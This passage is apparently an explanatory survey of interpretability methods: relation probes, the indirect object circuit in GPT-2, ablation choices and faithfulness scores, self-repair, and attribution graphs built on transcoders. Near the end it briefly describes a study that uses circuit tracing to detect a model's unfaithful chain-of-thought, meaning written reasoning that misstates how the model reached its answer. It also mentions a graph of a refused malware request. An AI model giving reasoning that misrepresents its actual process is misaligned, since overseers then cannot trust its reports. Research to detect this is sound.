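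The prediction was weaker in the six other models, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.69. In GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, multiplying the subject's vector by the output matrix predicted the match rate better than the lens did. On Qwen3 8B, the lens's correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 depending on the neutral prompt. The evidence is therefore stronger for the idea that the subject's vector matters than for this way of measuring it. Relations with very few answers are an exception, since a map can output the correct one of two genders even if nobody is known for their gender.

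Rohweder and colleagues also tested the parts of the maps separately, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, all of which OLMo answered correctly. The map for capitals gave the correct capital for 12 countries. It still gave 12 when they kept its constant *b* but replaced $\beta W s$ with the same term from the largest-city map. The constant alone gave none, and combining it with the term from a prompt about currencies gave 6. For capitals, the constant seems to determine which relation the map expresses, while the matrix supplies associations with the country. This differs from word forms, where the matrix did well without any constant. The evidence is from closely related pairs of relations, and the reverse swap worked less well, giving 8 of the largest cities compared with 12 for the original largest-city map.

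Comparing only the first token also gave misleading results here. Two relations about presidents initially had perfect match rates, but only because the model and the map both produced a bare space before the year. After correction, the rates were 74% and 79%. Without the correction, the main correlation would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74. For people's universities, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a match is weak evidence that the map found the right one.

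### Which words a relation probe credits

In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear probes to identify the relation that a sentence expresses, whereas the maps above start from a known relation and predict the answer. They gave the model a sentence with one or both names blanked out and had it write the completed text. Just before it wrote the last missing name, they recorded what each attention head added to the residual stream. A probe trained on five examples of each relation then used these values to choose among 16 relations, such as "mother" or "crosses" (a bridge and its river). The average F1 score was 0.67 to 0.72 across four models. On Llama 3.1 8B, scores for individual relations ranged from 0.40 for "part of" to 0.99 for "constellation".

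Since an attention head adds up what it reads from each position, the probe's input splits into one part per token. Popovič and Färber use this to define

$$\mathrm{TokenScore}(j) = \sum_m \Delta W_m\, x_{m,j}$$

where $x_{m,j}$ is the part of input number *m* that came from position *j*. $\Delta W_m$ is the probe's weight on that input for the predicted relation, minus a weighted average of its weights for the other relations. For a sentence about a bridge over a river, the high-scoring tokens included "crosses" but also "bridge". The second is a possible shortcut, because a sentence can mention a bridge without stating what it crosses.

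Popovič and Färber tested how far the probe relied on such cues by giving each token a typicality score, which was high if the token was common in the training examples of the predicted relation and rare in the examples of other relations. The rank correlation between typicality and TokenScore averaged only 0.10 to 0.12, depending on the model. TokenScore closely followed typicality in 5% to 8% of the probe's wrong predictions. Popovič and Färber concluded that the probe's decisions did not depend mainly on typical words.

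The weak correlation is evidence against the probe merely ranking words by how typical they are, but the probe could still rely on keywords a good deal. Nearly half of the positive TokenScore fell on words that were typical of the predicted relation. One or two such words could determine a prediction while the ranking of the others kept the overall correlation low. The typicality scores are also rough because they come from only five examples per relation, and many words in a new sentence may not appear in any of them. A strong correlation would have been ambiguous too, since a word like "crosses" is both typical of its relation and good evidence for it.

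TokenScore also assigns credit to positions, and by the middle layers the vector at "bridge" may contain information from earlier words. Replacing "bridge" with another noun and rerunning the model and the probe would test whether the probe depends on that word, but Popovič and Färber report no such intervention. They caution that the scores explain the probe's decision, not the model's internal computation. The model did not have to name the relation to write the missing name, and it may have relied on different words than the probe did.

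## Circuits, and how the method of ablation changes their scores

A circuit is a more detailed claim than a linear map because it specifies which attention heads carry out a behaviour and how they connect. The most studied example explains how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) attributed the behaviour to 26 heads. On the paper's prompts, built from 15 templates with random names, the full model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

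### What each group of heads passes on

In outline, the circuit finds the names, rules out the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. It has seven groups of heads:

| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | The word after the first "John" | That the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | The second "John" | That "John" has occurred before, and where |
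| Induction | 4 | The second "John" | The same signal, found through the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | The last position | A signal that steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | The last position | The name they attend to, usually "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | The last position | The same name with the opposite sign, which lowers its logit |
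| Backup name mover | 8 | The last position | Little, unless the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads mostly pass on information about which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. Reversing the position information lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John", while reversing the information about which name to avoid lowered it only to 1.77.

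The circuit also predicts that if the model rules out whichever name occurs twice, repeating "Mary" should make it prefer the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the share of prompts on which GPT-2 preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

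### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching can't isolate a single connection, so Wang and colleagues developed path patching to test one at a time, from a sending head to a receiver. The receiver can be another head's input or the final vector. The method needs a second prompt with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to", and has four steps:

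1. Run both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again, holding every head at its original output except the sender, which gets its output from the second prompt. The feedforward blocks compute as usual.
3. Record the value that the receiver would now have.
4. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded value and let everything after it compute normally.

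The change in the logit difference measures how important the connection is. Step 2 holds the other heads fixed, so the sender can't affect the receiver through them.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. With the final vector as the receiver, patching three heads, the name movers, lowered the logit difference sharply, and patching two others raised it. They next used the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine which positions a head attends to, as the receiver and identified the four S-inhibition heads. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". In two more steps of the same kind, they found the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads.

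The search covered only attention heads and treated the feedforward blocks as part of the connections between them. But the model could not do the task when Wang and colleagues removed all the feedforward blocks after the first layer. The circuit therefore describes how attention heads move the names but leaves out other parts that the model needs.

### The share of the logit difference that remains

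To score a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and compare the remaining logit difference with the full model's:

$$\text{faithfulness score} = \frac{\text{average logit difference of the circuit}}{\text{average logit difference of the full model}} \times 100\%$$

The indirect object circuit had an average logit difference of 3.10, so its score is 3.10 / 3.56, or 87%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours "Mary" more strongly than the full model does, and a negative score means it favours "John".

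A high score doesn't show that a circuit is complete, because if a model has two redundant sets of heads, either one alone would score 100%. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether they still behaved alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random or formed one whole group. But a search for the most damaging sets found some that made the logit differences of the circuit and the model differ by as much as 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference. A circuit with half as many heads was also about as faithful as the full circuit, even though it left out the backup and negative name movers, which the model uses.

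### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros, mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on one other prompt. Suppose a head outside the circuit writes two numbers. The first is always 5 and means that a name comes next. The second is +1 or −1, depending on which name the head makes more likely.

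| Ablation | A name comes next | Which name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | +1 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 |
| Resample | 5 | +1 or −1, depending on the other prompt |

Zero ablation removes all the information in a component's output, including the information that a name should come next. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, so they instead replaced activations with their mean over prompts containing three unrelated names. Mean and resample ablation both keep what the prompts have in common, but resampling can also introduce evidence for a wrong answer.

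Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found an extreme case in a circuit for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With resample ablation, the circuit's accuracy was 0%, because the replacement values always came from a prompt about a different sport. Even ablating the whole model with mean values gave about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. The researchers who found the circuit only wanted to locate where recall happens, so the 0% doesn't refute their work.

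The choice of ablation method also affects which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny model, compiled from a known program, that reports the fraction of letters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the letters' positions, which are the same in every prompt. The circuit has to include this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact. Three automatic search methods had appeared to miss part of the true circuit, but the researchers who tested them had defined the true circuit by zero ablation and searched with resampling. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both, and had all three methods ablate connections, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

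They conclude that the correct circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone chooses an ablation. Researchers should use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next, and mean ablation if they take that prediction for granted.

### How far the indirect object score moves

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of circuits and components and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They then retested the indirect object circuit, changing one choice at a time:

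| Change to the original test | Effect on the 87% score |
|---|---|
| Ablating connections instead of whole heads | Rises to nearly 150% on average |
| Resample instead of mean values | Falls, but the fall is not statistically clear when ablating connections |
| Ablating at all positions, not only those outside the circuit | Falls |
| Averaging over more prompts to get the mean values | Rises |
| Averaging each prompt's percentage instead of the logit differences | Rises substantially |

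The first change matters most, because Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating heads. Their test left every connection between the circuit's heads in place, even unlisted ones such as those from the previous-token heads to the name movers. Ablating the unlisted connections tests the circuit as they described it. A score near 150% is a worse match to the full model than 87%.

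The last change affects only the arithmetic. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average, 2.0, by the full model's, 2.25, gives a score of 89%. But the circuit retains 75% on the first prompt and 200% on the second, and averaging those percentages gives 138%. A prompt on which the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits can produce a very large percentage, and some prompts in the real test had scores of tens of thousands of percent.

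Scores also varied widely among ordinary prompts. The middle half of scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and prompts that named John first scored higher than prompts that named Mary first. Very high scores partly offset very low ones in the average, so an average of 87% doesn't mean that the circuit reproduces most of the logit difference on a typical prompt.

Scores for the circuit that completes Python documentation in a four-layer model were similarly unstable. In the original test, the circuit chose the right variable name on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections, the circuit scored much higher if they used mean values as replacements than if they used resampled ones. Restricting the circuit to the token positions in its published description lowered the scores sharply. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in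 Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, a 2024 study of how models read ambiguous sentences, reports circuits of learned features with scores of 348% and 7%.

### Self-repair

Ablating a head can understate its importance if backup heads take over, an effect called self-repair. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although path patching had shown that these heads had the largest positive direct effects on the output. The backup name movers had started copying "Mary" to the output, and the negative name movers lowered the logit for "Mary" less than before, with one of them raising it instead.

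*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of this compensation to the two negative name movers. These heads suppress names that earlier heads have already promoted, so they have less to suppress when the name movers are removed. The backup heads compensate by a different mechanism.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. They define

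$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Ablation would then understate the head's direct effect by 60%.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes when they resampled one head at a time. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. Researchers therefore can't correct ablation results by a fixed percentage.

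Some of this repair involves no other head. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a measure of its size, *S*. Removing a head often makes the vector smaller, which increases everything that remains. If *S'* is the size after ablation and no later part responds,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

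Suppose the logit is 15, the direct effect falls by 0.5 and *S*/*S'* is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in size offsets more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair.

The amount of rescaling depends on the method of ablation. On the 2% of tokens where one head in the smaller Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, the vector shrank in 91% of cases with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Path patching straight to the output holds the other heads fixed, which prevents them from repairing the effect of the ablation, but the rescaling still occurs.

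### Whether the score picks the better circuit

Researchers also use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits, often with software that searches for the best one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how reliable the scores are for this purpose. They took published circuits and replaced between one component and 75% of the components with the same number from outside the circuit. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. For comparison, they measured how often the circuit gave the right kind of answer on new prompts, which for most tasks meant the same answer as the full model. The table shows how often the circuit that did worse on the new prompts got the better score.

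| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Completing a date range with a later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

For circuits found by four automatic methods, the rate with resampling was 13% to 24%.

The comparison puts mean and zero ablation at a disadvantage, because Geng and colleagues always used resampling to test the circuits on new prompts. Some disagreement is also natural, since a circuit can match the model's probabilities more closely overall and still get more top answers wrong. In the resampling column, the circuits that wrongly scored better did worse by an average of only 1 to 4 percentage points. With zero ablation on the date task, however, the average gap was 26 points, which is too large to be a near tie.

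Geng and colleagues argue that ablation gives the circuit's own heads inputs they would never receive in a normal run, so the score partly depends on how well the circuit handles those inputs. Restoring selected signals from the full model reversed 96 of 100 wrong choices. The researchers had picked these cases for the test, so the result shows that unusual inputs can cause wrong choices but not how often this happens.

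Newer benchmarks avoid relying on a single score. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark with four tasks and five models, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a competition based on it. The competition averaged faithfulness over circuits of many sizes, so no method could gain from a convenient size cutoff. Combining several methods worked well, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, scores circuits in six ways, including whether the search finds the same circuit on a new sample of data.

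The choice of prompts also affects the scores. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used one automatic method to find circuits containing 5% of GPT-2's connections. The circuit found on prompts that named Mary first scored −0.12 on those prompts and 0.20 on prompts that named John first. The circuit found on the John-first prompts scored only 0.12 on them. At this size, the method didn't reliably find the best circuit even for the prompts it was run on.

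### A direction learned from examples

Activation patching copies a whole vector, whereas distributed alignment search copies only part of it. In its simplest form, it learns one direction *a*, a vector of length 1, and changes the original vector *h* to

$$h' = h + (h_{\text{source}} \cdot a - h \cdot a)\,a$$

Suppose *h* is (2, 1) for "The keys", the source vector is (−1, 3) for "The key", and *a* is (1, 0). The new vector is (−1, 1), with its first number from the source and its second from *h*. Training adjusts *a* until this change makes the model give the source's answer, here "is". The direction that training finds may work only for the examples it used.

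Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, compared patching with learned directions on sentences like "The man knows who the teacher liked". This sentence can end after "liked", but with "that" instead of "who" it needs an object such as "her". In Pythia 1B, patching identified three heads in the middle layers that mattered across seven constructions of this kind. When the test sentences used entirely new vocabulary, patching gave much the same map, but the effects of the learned directions were much weaker.

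Patching has an advantage in this comparison because it fits no direction, so it can't overfit one. Distributed alignment search also came closer to the patching results when Kumon and Yanaka applied it to single heads. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, it was the best method for locating a variable inside a vector, but they compared it with methods such as single neurons and learned features, not with patching the whole vector, so both results can be right. They suggest that a learned direction may be useful, but only after it has been tested on words that did not appear in training.

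Kumon and Yanaka also multiplied the outputs of the three heads by up to 2 and tested the model on BLiMP. Amplifying the heads improved or maintained accuracy on sentences with the same kind of dependency. It also helped with subject-verb agreement when another noun came between subject and verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet". The heads evidently affect grammar beyond the constructions used to identify them, so calling them "the heads for *who*-clauses" would be too narrow.

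### Information that is present but unused

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested whether a model uses the information that a probe finds in it. They trained small transformers to find one digit of a number *N* written in base *B*. The digits have positions *D* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, counted from the right, and the answer is

$$y = \Big\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \Big\rfloor \bmod B$$

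where the brackets mean rounding down and "mod *B*" means the remainder after dividing by *B*. For *N* = 255, *B* = 16 and *D* = 1, the quotient 255/16 is 15.9, which rounds down to 15, so the answer is 15. Three models trained from different starting points averaged 99.83% accuracy on new combinations of *N* and *B*.

The formula suggests that a model might compute $N/B^D$ first, then finish the calculation. Linear probes seemed to confirm this. They predicted $N/B^D$ from the vector at the position of *D* with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 would be perfect, while a regression on *N*, *B* and *D* themselves reached only 0.50.

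Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from the position of *D* with values from a second prompt. The models switched to the second prompt's answer in 99.84% of cases when that prompt differed only in *D*, but kept their original answer every time when it differed only in *N* or only in *B*. So the output positions were reading which digit to report, not the quotient stored there. If the output had relied on the quotient, changing *N* should have changed the answer. With *N* = 100, for example, the quotient would be 6.25 and the answer 6.

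The quotient was also substantially decodable in untrained networks with random weights. A good probe result may therefore reflect the architecture and the way the numbers enter the model, rather than a step the model learned. Comparing probes on trained and untrained networks would reveal part of this problem, but only the intervention showed what information from that position affected the output.

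The finding concerns one route in models that perform a single artificial task. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output positions combine *N*, *B* and *D*, so the models may still compute the quotient there.

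## Attribution graphs built on a replacement model

Wang and colleagues' circuit describes attention heads but leaves out the feedforward blocks, although GPT-2 can't do the task without them. The neurons in these blocks are hard to interpret because many respond to several apparently unrelated things. To get around this problem, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a second network to imitate the feedforward blocks with parts that are easier to interpret (*Circuit Tracing*, March 2025). They used these parts to draw attribution graphs, each of which traces one prediction on one prompt from the input tokens to the output. They tested the method mainly on an 18-layer research model and also applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

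### Swapping neurons for features

The imitation is called a transcoder. It takes the input of a feedforward block and tries to reproduce the output using features, which are artificial neurons trained so that only a few are active at a time. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's feedforward block and every later one:

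$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists the features' activations, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the imitated output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises the difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the block's real output, as well as the amount of feature activity. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token.

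Substituting the transcoder for the feedforward blocks gives a replacement model. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so Ameisen and colleagues make a local version for each prompt. They fix the attention weights and normalisation scaling at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. They also add an error term to each transcoder output, equal to the difference between the original feedforward output and the transcoder's. The local version's output then matches the original model's exactly.

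The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Suppose a feedforward block adds 10 to some internal signal and the features supply only 8, so the error term supplies the other 2. If a change in an earlier layer then lowers the block's real output to 4 and the features' output to 5, the local version gives 7 instead of 4, because the error term stays at 2.

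Fixing the attention weights, as LRP also does, makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes between them, through the residual stream and the attention heads. A source with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5, and the target's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. Error terms have only outgoing edges, since nothing in the graph explains where they come from.

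### From "Digital" to "DAG"

The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model has to work out the acronym from the prompt.

Three features are active at "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Ameisen and colleagues group them because only the word's initial D matters here and all three feed the same later features. They also group the features for "Analytics" and those for "Group". Each group promotes features for writing its word's initial in the right place, with D first, A second and G third. These features feed others for writing "DA" and "DAG", which raise the logit of "DAG". The word groups also raise this logit directly, through the attention heads alone. Other features indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that the N is already there.

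"National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph doesn't show.

To test the graph, they returned to the original model and set all the features in a group to the negative of their usual activation. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" affected the features for "DA", as the graph predicted. Suppressing the "DA" features had only a minor effect on the output. Suppressing the single feature for A in second place also had only a minor effect until they suppressed it five times as strongly.

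### Whether the replacement works like the model

An attribution graph can mislead if the replacement model computes the answer differently from the original model, or if the graph leaves out too much of what the replacement model does.

The simplest check on the replacement model is how often its most likely next token matches the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement without error terms or fixed attention weights, and the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model matched on 50% of prompts. They had selected prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, where many words are easy to predict. The replacement was less accurate for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

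Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the replacement model uses the same steps as the original. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer show features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other across several layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapses the repeated Copenhagen features into layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but the graph misrepresents the original model if that model does contain the longer chain.

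A stricter check makes the same change inside the original and replacement models and compares how their later layers respond. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The differences grew considerably over the following layers. Larger transcoders matched the original model's outputs more often but seemed to reproduce these responses slightly less well, so a replacement model that matches outputs better may not reflect the original's mechanism better.

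### How much comes from error terms

Two scores measure how much the graph depends on error terms. Both are computed by scaling the absolute values of the edges entering each node to sum to one, then adding up the products of these scaled values along all paths to the output. Attention rollout combines attention weights in much the same way, and both methods ignore possible cancellation between positive and negative effects.

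The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that starts at input tokens rather than error terms. Completeness is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come directly from error terms, weighted by the node's influence on the output. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error term, and the feature gets 70% from tokens and 30% from another error term. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. Completeness is higher, at (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7) / 1.8, or about 76%, because it counts all of the feature's input to the output, including the part that started at an error term.

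When the model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", the graph has a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the output comes from error terms. A graph built with transcoders trained separately for each layer has nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37. Ameisen and colleagues present this prompt as representative, but the values are for a single example.

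Some graphs explain much less. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled request to write malware. In the graph of that refusal, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

### What pruning removes

Before pruning, the graph accounts exactly for the activity of every feature in the local replacement on that prompt. But even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then discard the weakest edges between them. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For another acronym prompt, they varied how much influence to keep and recalculated completeness, counting the removed nodes as errors:

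| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning can remove many small effects that matter together. For example, it could remove a hundred features that each supply 0.2% of the influence and together supply a fifth of it.

The published diagrams are simpler still, showing a few groups of features chosen by hand. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain, because they omit features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those indicating that a prompt is a maths problem. The scores above therefore don't apply to the diagrams most readers see.

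### Suppressing and injecting features

In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in turn and measured how the activations of later features changed in the original model. The sizes of these changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. This supports the graphs, but it doesn't test whether they correctly predict if one feature excites or inhibits another. Some of the agreement is also expected, because with attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another follows almost automatically from the weights used to calculate the edge between them. Such a test is more informative about whether the effects continue through further features to the output.

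In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for the addition problem 36 + 59, some features handle the final digits and others the approximate size of the sum. One feature responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Suppressing the features for the final 6 should therefore disrupt the last digit of the answer but leave its size about right. With those features suppressed, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The 8 could come from adding 9 to itself, but the same reasoning would suggest an answer of 92 when the final 9 is suppressed, and the model answered 91. The graph was enough to predict that the last digit would be wrong, but not which digit would replace it.

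These interventions were often stronger than anything in an ordinary run. To change the output, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, although activations are normally never negative. When they injected a feature that was inactive on a prompt, they often set its activation well above its usual range. They also typically tried different ranges of layers and kept the one with the largest effect. They suspect such strong interventions are necessary because a group of features captures only part of a mechanism. That may be right, but strong interventions also make an effect easier to find.

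The successful examples were selected from a larger set of prompts. Only about 25% of prompts gave the researchers a satisfying insight, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of third-party notes on the method.

### Why one token reads another

Most seriously, attribution graphs omit why attention heads attend to particular tokens. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows direct edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not why the heads attended to that word. Presumably they did so because it followed the first "Aunt". Researchers had already explained this behaviour in smaller models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method may be a step backwards here.

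They found the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph attributed the answer "B" to a feature that is active on tokens after "(B)", which does not explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. By investigating further, they found three features that seemed to mark correct answers, and interventions confirmed that these were crucial.

Explaining attention would require edges from pairs of features. Before the softmax, a head's raw attention score depends on the vector at the position that reads and the vector at the position it reads from. If each vector is a sum of features, the score splits into

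$$s = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a_j\, \big(d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j\big)$$

where *i* ranges over the features at the reading position, *j* over those at the other position, *d* is the vector that a feature adds, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix from the head. In the example, one large term might pair "this word is Aunt" with "the previous word was Aunt". With 100 active features at each position, however, there are 10,000 pairs for every head and every pair of positions. Ameisen and colleagues proposed this approach but warned that a pattern of attention may also be spread over several heads, so explaining each head separately could mislead.

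Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and found that, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people suppress features that promote declining to answer. A larger transcoder or a better account of attention would not automatically show which inactive features to look for.

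### Later uses of the graphs

Anthropic released the method as an open-source library, *circuit-tracer*, in May 2025. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps. The library computes graphs for models that already have transcoders and lets users test a graph by setting its features to any value. Training the transcoders takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes 210 hours on one H100, a processor used for AI, for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and about 3,800 hours for a 9-billion-parameter one.

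Later studies have built on the graphs without necessarily solving the attention problem. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* automates the labelling and grouping of features in the smaller Gemma model, but does not yet model how attention routes information. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, used the graphs to check the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Full graphs of long reasoning required too much computation, so they traced only a few informative tokens in each sentence and measured how much the structure of these graphs differed from that of the written reasoning. On four datasets, their method detected unfaithful reasoning better than the alternatives they tested. This is evidence that the graphs contain useful information, but a graph can help classify reasoning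 without accurately describing each step.

### Whether the neurons needed replacing

The case for transcoders depends partly on the belief that a model's own neurons are too hard to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads unrelated concepts over the same neurons. Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, had helped establish this idea in earlier work, but argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that it was the wrong explanation for the best-known examples.

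The essay's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. The audit apparently counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each a pole. By its estimate, about 90% of poles have a single main job, though many also have minor offshoots with a related meaning. Roughly 7% combine two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata thinks the offshoots arise as neurons generalise during training. One neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy" and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

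Some of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image model. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with a better architecture and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. In versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, and did not combine unrelated ones. Although limited to image models, this result is more persuasive than reinterpreting one neuron, because superposition should increase as a network gets smaller.

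Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the language model GPT-2 XL. In 2023, he could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons. The newsletter thezvi cautions that the rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the two figures come from different models and the tools had changed. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on how many weak activations an audit includes and how broadly it defines a single meaning.

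*NeuronScope* (2026) uses AI agents to break down what activates a neuron and cluster the results by meaning. Without its refinement step, the method found an average of about five clusters per neuron in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Cammarata might describe some of those neurons as having one main function with offshoots. Both results could be right because they depend so much on the definition, so counting meanings won't settle the disagreement.

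Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several examples still seem to have unrelated meanings, according to IBTimes UK. He also doubts that explaining part of what a neuron does guarantees a complete picture, since the neuron may have a different role in combination with others. *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review report, mentions two more critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

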